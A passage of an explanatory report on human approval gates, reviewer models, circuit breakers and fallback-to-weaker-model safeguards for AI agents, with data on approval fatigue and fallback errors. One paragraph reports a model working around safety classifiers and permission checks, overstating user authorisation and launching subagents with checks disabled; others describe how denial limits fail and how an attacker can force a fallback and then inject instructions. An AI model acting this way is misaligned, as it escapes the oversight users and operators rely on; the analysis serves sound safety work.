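| Buying something | Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Before every purchase |
| Sending or posting a message | Mistral's Work | Before every message |
| Creating, changing or deleting a record | Mistral's Work | Before every change to an outside system |
| Logging in | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Before entering login details or answering a test that screens out software |

Mistral's trigger depends only on the type of operation, so software can apply it without judging how serious the action is. The drawback is that users must confirm a note in a shared calendar just as they must confirm an email to every customer. OpenAI's 2025 agent had a narrower trigger, requiring permission before "actions of consequence", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. This means fewer questions, but something has to decide which actions are consequential. OpenAI has since withdrawn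 the agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, so the autonomy levels that Staufer and colleagues gave it describe a product that is no longer available.

Dots can also prepare a task automatically and ask only before the final step. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

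Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so it expects to ask them for confirmation less often. How much protection users would give up depends on how well they answer those requests now.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic measured this for coding agents in the study that produced the 13.6% catch rate. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer model.

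The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

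If the two kinds of reviewer had made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116 commands. They caught fewer, which suggests that some commands were hard for both. Yang found the same overlap between pairs of AI judges. This overlap limits how much a second reviewer can add.

Real users might catch more than the testers did, because they know what they meant by an instruction like "clean up this branch". The testers were working on somebody else's task and didn't have that knowledge. Knowing the user's intent could help because most of auto mode's misses in Anthropic's earlier tests came from misjudging whether the user had consented to an action.

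The setting was artificial in other ways too. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic ran the study to support making auto mode the default. The study doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the comparison covers only the harmful commands that were missed. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for chance to explain, and the testers' low catch rate is hard to dismiss because the harmful commands were meant to be obvious.

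### Approval fatigue

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic calls the testers' decline approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts.

Some of the decline may come from differences between the people tested. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the group that had already seen 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly and would have missed the command anyway.

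With the shop's costs, asking a reviewer with a 5% catch rate is worthwhile only in a narrow range, when the chance of fraud is between about 0.40% and 0.51%. Fatigue can't fully explain the poor results, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, but the figure alone can't show that. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The 3% that users reject must include many harmless commands they didn't want, so the rejection rate doesn't show the share of harmful commands they catch. Measuring that share requires planting known mistakes, as in the tester study and Weber and Taneja's seeded checks.

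Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are clearer evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Requiring approval for every action may therefore lead many users to turn off the prompts entirely.

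### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared the two arrangements outside the laboratory by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate unwanted harm from harm the user requested.

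Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the tester study, but the percentages describe flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, these rates would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, despite auto mode's lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or the share it flagged.

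Users also chose their own mode. Because Anthropic recommends manual review for live infrastructure, manual sessions may have involved riskier work. Randomly assigning users to a mode, as MASAI did with women and readers, would remove this problem.

### Asking about a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

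A plan describes what the agent will do in terms the user can compare with what they wanted, while the user may learn little from a command such as "make clean". The agent also presents a plan once per task, before it has done any work that a refusal would waste.

The 39% shows that users read plans and are willing to reject them, which is necessary for catching harm. It isn't a catch rate, because most people who reject a plan probably just prefer a different approach. A version of the tester study with a dangerous step hidden in a plan would measure how much harm users catch.

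A plan also can't replace every later check, because the agent may not yet know which job it will cancel or which file it will overwrite. But a plan could make those checks more accurate. Claude Code's reviewer missed far fewer out-of-scope actions when Yang, Zhou and colleagues stated the limits in the request. An approved plan that named those limits would give the reviewer the same information, although the researchers didn't test this.

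ChatGPT Wallet applies a similar idea to a single action by showing the user what they are buying and what it costs. An agent could do the same before deleting files by listing them and stating that no backup exists.

### How experienced users supervise

Users let an agent run without manual approval more often as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from before auto mode's launch, when the software asked about each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

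Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic infers that experienced users had moved from approving individual actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that these users "don't intervene much more often".

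People most often interrupted the agent to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. The interruptions show that someone was paying attention, but not that they would catch a harmful command in time, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and a deletion takes much less.

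The comparison is also between different people. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

The agent sometimes starts the conversation. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the main reasons it stopped were:

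- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before an action (11%)

So only about one stop in nine was a request for confirmation. Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested could hardly tell their good patches from their bad ones, so an agent's own questions are useful alongside a gate but can't reliably replace it.

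In the same study, only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A gate that requested confirmation only for these would prompt the user about once every 125 actions, or 50 times in about 6,250 actions. The 0.8% is a model's estimate from limited context. About half the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be much higher for an agent that mostly sends messages or makes payments.

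### What the law asks of human oversight

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants them to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but the tester study gives the argument some support.

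Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mostly follows this approach. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so it does not cover a shopping or coding agent merely because the agent acts alone. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override their output and stop them. The article requires confirmation only when a system uses someone's face or other biometric data to identify them at a distance. Two qualified people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

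The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies therefore need to check the current timetable for their type of system.

Singapore's model governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and more specific about agents. It asks organisations to choose when a person must approve an action, such as when the action is irreversible, and to check regularly that this oversight still works. Neither text sets a minimum catch rate, so a company could collect an approval for every important action while its reviewers missed most of the dangerous ones.

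### Approvals that go out of date

Even a careful approval can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which needs senior approval. If the software checks only that an approval exists, it will still pay the claim.

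Comparing the new amount with the limit just before payment would catch this case. It would not catch another of their examples, in which a senior underwriter approves insurance for a building after reviewing three exceptions to the company's guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The underwriter still has the authority to approve the policy and the approval is still on file, but the underwriter gave it without knowing about the fourth exception.

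Their remedy ties each approval to the facts behind it:

1. When someone approves an action, the software records the facts, the version of the rules and the approver's authority.
2. It issues an *allowance*, a permission to act that depends on this record.
3. It logs every later change to the case. If a change affects anything in the record, the allowance lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the old value returns.
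4. Immediately before the action, the software checks that the allowance is still valid, and lets no other change in between the check and the action.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 hand-written cases through this system and through a simpler one that checked each approval only once.

| Result | Checked once | Tied to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals noticed | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
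| Actions that took effect but should not have | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| Harmless cases held up needlessly | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In the one remaining bad outcome, the action was valid when the software sent it, but the facts changed before the outside system finished, and the software had to compensate for the effect afterwards.

The simpler system was bound to do worse because its designers had given it no way to check again. The same people wrote the rules, the cases and the expected results, and they acknowledge that a system that reapplied its rules just before each action could have detected many of the same changes. The replay shows that the design does what its specification requires, but not how often approvals go out of date in a real company.

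The choice of which facts to track also matters. When the software cancelled allowances after any change to a case, five cases full of irrelevant updates led to 74 repeat decisions and five needless cancellations. Tracking only the facts that mattered to each decision eliminated both. But if the designers leave out a relevant fact, the software will let an outdated approval through.

This protection also increased the number of actions sent to a person from 5 to 14. If that happened in a real office, reviewers would see more prompts, and in the tester study, people who had seen more prompts caught less.

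### When nobody is free to answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and many of its traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a vehicle may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

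Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to California's transport regulator. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the vehicles had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some vehicles stayed at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

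Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. Over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total doesn't measure how many vehicles were waiting for an answer.

The city's account also attributes the delayed answers to a surge in requests, but it describes the damage more fully. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that staff or emergency crews had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The authority also reports more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, but it appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency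 dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes.

Queues behave this way because delay rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Suppose a supervisor at the shop takes two minutes on average to answer a request, and both the arrivals and the answering times vary at random. If u is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up, a standard formula gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on a new one:

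wait = 2 minutes × u / (1 − u)

When a supervisor is busy half the time, people wait two minutes. When the supervisor is busy 90% of the time, they wait 18 minutes, and at 95% they wait 38. If 60 requests arrive an hour and the supervisor can answer only 30, the queue grows by 30 every hour.

Planning for average demand doesn't prevent this, because requests often have a common cause. One power cut made many vehicles uncertain at the same time. The shop would face the same problem if its list of approved suppliers went offline and every invoice needed human confirmation. Outsiders would need the ratio of remote workers to vehicles to judge whether Waymo had enough staff for such an event, but the company declined to disclose it at a city hearing in March, SFCTA reports.

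Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives vehicles enough context to cross more intersections without requesting confirmation. In effect, this moves some crossings from confirmation mode to automatic mode. Waymo gives no figure for how many requests this eliminates or how safe those crossings are without human confirmation.

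Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but an agent must still be able to wait safely. If the shop's agent leaves an invoice unpaid overnight, as Zabolotnii's contract would require, the shop pays a late fee. But a taxi that stops in the middle of an intersection to wait for confirmation causes harm while it waits. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its vehicles to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

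## Restricted fallback modes and what triggers them

Parking was a safe choice for Waymo because a parked car needs no further decisions. Aircraft and vehicle engineers usually design a simple, safe behaviour like this first, then work out exactly when the system must switch to it.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the standard fallback arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the work because it performs best, but it is too complicated to verify fully. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can show that it is safe. A monitor switches control between the two. Sha calls this the Simplex architecture and gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

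The simple controller can't rescue the system from every situation, just as brakes can't save a car that is one metre from a wall at full speed. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the system is still in a *recoverable state*, one from which that controller can bring it to safety.

Suppose an AI system drives a cart towards a barrier at 10 metres per second. The simple controller only brakes, slowing the cart by 5 metres per second every second. A switch works like this:

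1. The monitor reads the cart's position and speed ten times a second.
2. It calculates the worst that the AI controller could do before the next reading. At full acceleration (2 metres per second, every second), the cart would travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second.
3. It calculates the braking distance from there, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration: 10.2² / (2 × 5), or 10.4 metres.
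4. It adds the two distances. If the barrier is more than 11.41 metres away, the AI controller keeps control for another tenth of a second.
5. If the barrier is closer, the monitor cuts off the AI controller and applies the brakes.

The cart needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but a monitor that ignored the tenth of a second before its next reading would act too late. A cart 10.5 metres away at one reading could be 9.5 metres away and moving faster at the next, when it would need 10.4 metres to stop.

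This works without anyone verifying the AI controller. The guarantee depends on the monitor, the brakes and the numbers in the calculation. If a wet floor cut the deceleration from 5 to 4, the cart would need 13 metres to stop and would hit the barrier even if the monitor followed its rule.

### Aircraft and automated vehicles

Aviation engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. The standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, describes how to apply it to aircraft with functions too complex to verify by ordinary means. A safety monitor tracks the complex function, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when the aircraft nears a limit. Developers can then focus verification on the monitor, switch and recovery function.

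The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, is the best-known example. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a map of the terrain. When the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control. The complex controller here is the pilot, who may have fainted or become disoriented.

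The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. It acts so late because its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Pilots often fly low on purpose, and they might switch off a system that kept interrupting them, much as many Claude Code users switched off permission prompts.

For automated vehicles, the safe state is a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't continue. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond for at least ten seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately. UN negotiators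 have also drafted a broader regulation that covers driverless vehicles.

### Denial limits and circuit breakers

Most fallback triggers for software agents count past events, such as refusals or failures, and don't predict whether the agent is about to enter an unrecoverable state. Engineers often call these triggers circuit breakers, after the electrical switch that cuts power when the current is too high.

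| System | Trigger | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with a user present | The reviewer blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total | Routine actions run as before; the user decides on the rest |
| Claude Code, with nobody to ask | The same | The blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working |
| Codex | The reviewer denies 3 requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50, in one turn | Nothing more in that turn; the user can start another |
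| Microsoft's network agents | Failures rise sharply across all categories of incident | Advice only; people carry out the repairs |
| AWS's gateway | An operator adds a rule that forbids every action | The agent can write replies but can't use any tool behind the gateway |

The behavior in the second row has changed since auto mode launched. Claude Code originally ended the process, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the run continue. A series of mistaken blocks therefore no longer destroys hours of unattended work. However, the limit also no longer restrains a persistent agent when nobody is watching.

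Each time an agent proposes a harmful action, the reviewer has another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the reviewer misses each one with 17% probability, the rate Anthropic measured on overeager actions. If the misses are independent, the reviewer has a 57% chance (0.83³) of blocking all of the first three. In the other 43% of cases, at least one harmful action runs before the limit applies. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has run is 84%. The real figures may be lower when the agent repeats the same action, because the reviewer will probably reach the same verdict again.

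Agents sometimes look for ways around a block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which the model, trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In some, the model overstated what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. These episodes made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

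The two coding agents also count blocked actions differently. Claude Code totals them over the whole session, so with a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Codex measures the rate of denials within a window of 50 requests. If every sixth request were denied, no window would contain more than nine denials and Codex's breaker would never trip, while Claude Code would reach its limit on the 120th reviewed action. Using a total catches slow, repeated attempts but is more likely to interrupt a long, harmless session. Neither company gives measurements to support its numbers.

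Codex and Claude Code are both designed to distinguish refusals from faults. According to OpenAI, Codex handles timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action was unsafe. Claude Code doesn't count a denial towards its limits if a separate safety check refused the reviewer's own request. However, when Anthropic's servers do the reviewing, Claude Code can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

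Microsoft's breakers respond to failed repairs, which are closer to harm than refusals are. The breakers also react later, because some repairs have to fail first. Malik reports that when the agents can't repair a fault, they still add diagnostic details and suggest actions to the engineers. He doesn't say how high the failure rate must be to trip either breaker.

An operator who discovers an attack can use the AWS rule, which doesn't depend on any count, to cut off all of the gateway's tools at once. This prevents new calls but doesn't reverse earlier ones, so a payment that has already left the gateway will still proceed.

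### Routing suspicious requests to a weaker model

A fallback can also switch the agent to a less capable model. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which had weaker hacking skills.

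Some restrictions are only partial because the same request can be legitimate or criminal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a person who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might own the code or be planning to break into it. Refusing everyone would hinder people who defend computer systems. Switching to a weaker model still gives honest users some help while reducing the help criminals get.

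OpenAI let users regain the stronger model by verifying their identity, and companies could apply for access for a whole team. At first, many of the restrictions applied to whole accounts, so a developer whose security work looked suspicious could lose the stronger model for other work too. OpenAI planned to switch to judging individual requests in most cases. It expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but did not say how often it would reroute legitimate requests by mistake.

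In June 2026, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 held back a suspicious response while it ran another check, and the user could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. This control did not switch models in Codex without telling the user. An account with many recent flagged requests could face extra checks on every request, including unrelated ones. These checks ended once recent activity no longer met the criteria, but new suspicious requests could extend them.

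Companies that use OpenAI's most capable cyber models through its API now face a harsher restriction. *Cybersecurity checks* warns that they may temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. The page refers to a 7-day period and lets companies appeal to regain access sooner. If a company gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one user's behaviour could cut off all the company's other users.

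OpenAI's present access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers for approved users:

- *Daybreak Blue* is open to individuals and organisations. It reduces refusals for defensive security work on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol.
- *Daybreak Red* is for approved organisations, and covers authorised attacks on their own systems as well as newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs another approval.

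According to OpenAI, approval alone changes nothing, because the reduced refusals are off until someone enables them. The tiers resemble trust levels, but OpenAI assigns them to users, based on identity, intended use and risk. An agent with a poor record therefore has the same access as one with a good record if the same approved person runs both. For this reason, OpenAI advises these customers to also review each of an agent's sensitive tool calls, and to block those calls when review is unavailable.

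### Anthropic's current fallbacks

Anthropic switches models automatically in its apps. Its safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content, check every request. The table combines the current rules from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Type of request | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
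|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as building exploits | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology that could help or harm, such as virology | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Some work on building leading AI models | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, but then a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers using the API get no fallback unless they set one up.

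The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so a page that an agent opens partway through a task can cause a switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so benchmark testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, relaxes some of the restrictions for vetted users. Its Cyber Verification Program does this for approved security work on Opus 5, but not yet on Opus 5.5. A similar programme for the life sciences gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models.

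### How many fallbacks are mistaken

Neither company publishes a false-block rate for these fallbacks, but some of Anthropic's figures limit how high it could be. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. If nearly all sessions are harmless, mistaken fallbacks can't have occurred in much more than 5% of harmless sessions.

The restriction affected some users much more than an average over all users would show. The first biology classifier covered almost the whole subject, so a biologist could hardly use the model, though a programmer might never have noticed the restriction. Testers at The Verge and Business Insider found that even "What are mitochondria" went to the weaker model, Silicon Canals reports, and a researcher at a disease-modelling institute had sessions fall back after typing only "Hello".

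In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that its classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, in case some are not. Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of cybersecurity use. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits. They also block a large fraction of low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but are meant to allow clearly benign uses, such as debugging.

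The margin has since narrowed in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistaken.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives from its cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1, released in September. The baseline is again missing. Anthropic's use of "false positive" also varies. The system card counts only uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose is not a false positive, even though the person who sent it still loses the stronger model.

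Comparing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a better idea of what users lose. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards, which intervened on some tasks. Cybersecurity is not among the subjects paddo lists, so the safeguards seem to have made Fable fail about three tasks that it should have been free to attempt. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may explain part of the difference.

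### When the fallback is easier to attack

In the Simplex architecture, engineers trust the fallback more than the system it replaces. This isn't the case when the fallback is a weaker language model. Nobody has verified Opus 4.8, and it is safer than Fable 5.1 only in that it gives less help to a user who wants to do harm.

Falling back to a weaker model is less safe when the user is honest and an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with its safeguards switched on, and paddo quotes the results from the system card. In one test of coding tasks, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Fable answered the other 369, and no attack on those succeeded. Against a stronger attacker, 64% of requests went to a weaker model and Fable answered the other 2,826. Every successful attack was on a request that went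 to a weaker model. In a test of agents that operate a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against a fallback model.

These figures don't prove that switching models caused the successes. The classifiers pick out the requests that look most dangerous, so the fallback model receives the hardest cases, as RADAR's human reviewers do. A fair test would give the same attacks to the same model with switching turned off. Anthropic compared the two arrangements in its wider assessment of the model's behaviour, and Fable 5.1 with fallbacks did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

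An attacker might cause the switch deliberately. The classifiers also check web pages, so a page about malware could move an agent to the weaker model, and a second page could then attack it. A designer can reduce this risk by also restricting the fallback model's tools, for example by letting it read files but not send anything. Anthropic's switch changes the model but leaves the agent's tools in place.

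### When stopping does damage

Stopping avoids relying on an unreliable fallback, but it is safe only in some situations. In October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and came to a halt. Its software misjudged the collision and, without recognising that someone was under the car, tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over. Pulling over is usually safe, but in this case it dragged her about 20 feet.

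Software agents more often do harm by leaving work half finished. Suppose the shop's agent is moving 2,000 customers to a new payment provider. For each one, it deletes the old payment authorisation and then creates a new one. If a denial limit stops it between these two steps, that customer has no authorisation and their next payment fails. If the agent creates the new authorisation before deleting the old one, it can stop at any point and every customer will still have at least one that works.

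The order of the steps therefore determines which states are recoverable. To make long database operations recoverable, *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting them into short steps and pairing each step with a *compensating transaction* that undoes its effect. If the operation stops partway, the software either runs the compensating transactions in reverse order or continues from a saved point. These routines are fixed programs that engineers can test in advance, so they are the closest thing many agents could have to a verified simple controller.

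The Simplex rule also applies to software. Before each step, the gate should check that a tested routine could still finish or undo the work if the agent lost its permissions right after that step. Some steps, such as sending an email, have no such routine because they can't be undone. The agent should take those steps last, after everything they depend on is complete and any confirmation has been obtained.

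The denial limits in Claude Code and Codex count refusals without checking the state of the work, so the third block in a row could come at a harmless moment or in the middle of a migration. This matters little for most coding, because version control can restore the files. It matters much more when an agent works on live systems, which neither version control nor CAPER's snapshots can restore.

### Failing closed and failing open

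A gate also needs a rule for when a check returns no result. A gate that *fails closed* blocks the action, while one that *fails open* lets it proceed unchecked.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with immediate effect. Anthropic explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it failed closed by suspending both models for everyone, including Americans the order didn't cover. General access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days.

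Claude Code fails open in one case. If the reviewer model is unavailable for its final check of a subagent's record, Anthropic says the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is easier to defend than letting an unreviewed command run, because the subagent's actions have already been checked one by one, withholding the report wouldn't undo them, and the main agent's next actions will still be reviewed. The remaining danger is that the report contains planted instructions that the main agent follows despite the warning.

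The expected-cost rule can guide the choice. Without a working check, the agent can only act or hold back. For the shop's invoices, acting is cheaper when the chance of fraud is below 0.5%, so failing open looks like the better policy if one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent.

But an attacker may have caused the check to fail. Suppose the check crashes on 1% of genuine invoices and on half of fraudulent ones, because fraudsters have learned how to crash it. About 4.8% of the unchecked invoices would then be fraudulent, nearly ten times the threshold. The shop should use the chance of fraud among invoices whose check failed, which may be far higher than the chance among all invoices.

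### How to leave fallback

A system that leaves fallback too easily gets little protection from it. If the cart's monitor returned control the moment the barrier was 11.42 metres away, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. The usual remedy is to require a wider margin for leaving fallback than for entering it, like the gap between AWS's scores for entering and losing a tier. UN Regulation No. 157 is stricter and requires an engine restart before anyone can reactivate the system after the stopping manoeuvre.

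Software circuit breakers have a third state for testing whether a failed service has recovered. In the design that Michael Nygard popularised in *Release It!* (2007), a breaker that has cut off a failing service waits, then lets one request through as a trial. If the trial succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the breaker cuts the service off again. The trial is relevant evidence because it tests the service that failed, but one success is weak evidence that an occasional fault is gone.

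Existing agents use several kinds of exit:

| Fallback | How it ends |
|---|---|
| Claude Code returns to prompts | The user approves the prompted action, and auto mode resumes |
| Codex denies an action | The user can approve one retry of exactly that action, which the reviewer still checks |
| OpenAI runs extra checks on an account (GPT-5.6) | Suspicious activity falls below the criteria and a temporary period ends |
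| Claude switches to a weaker model | The user selects the stronger model again |

Of these ways out of a fallback mode, Claude Code's is the weakest safeguard. After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, a single approval lets the agent act on its own again. Since the professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, one approval is poor evidence that the problem is gone. Codex's override is narrower, and the reviewer may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. After a switch between Claude models, switching back too early may trigger another switch because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

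A time limit on a restricted mode suits causes that fade, such as a burst of suspicious requests. A broken component may still be broken when the time is up, so the restriction should stay until somebody finds and fixes the cause. The agent shouldn't be able to declare the problem solved, just as it can't raise its own trust level in the stricter proposals.

Operators should also check the work done around the time of the failure before normal operation resumes. Suppose the shop's refund log stops recording at 1:50 pm, and the gate detects this at 2:00 and withdraws the refund tool. An engineer repairs the log at 3:00, but it still has no entries for the ten minutes before the gate reacted. The shop should first compare its records with the bank's to find out which refunds went through. Otherwise the agent may look up a customer who was paid at 1:55, find no refund, and pay again. Once the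 records agree, the shop can return the tool in confirmation mode for the first few dozen refunds and restore automatic mode if the log records them all correctly.
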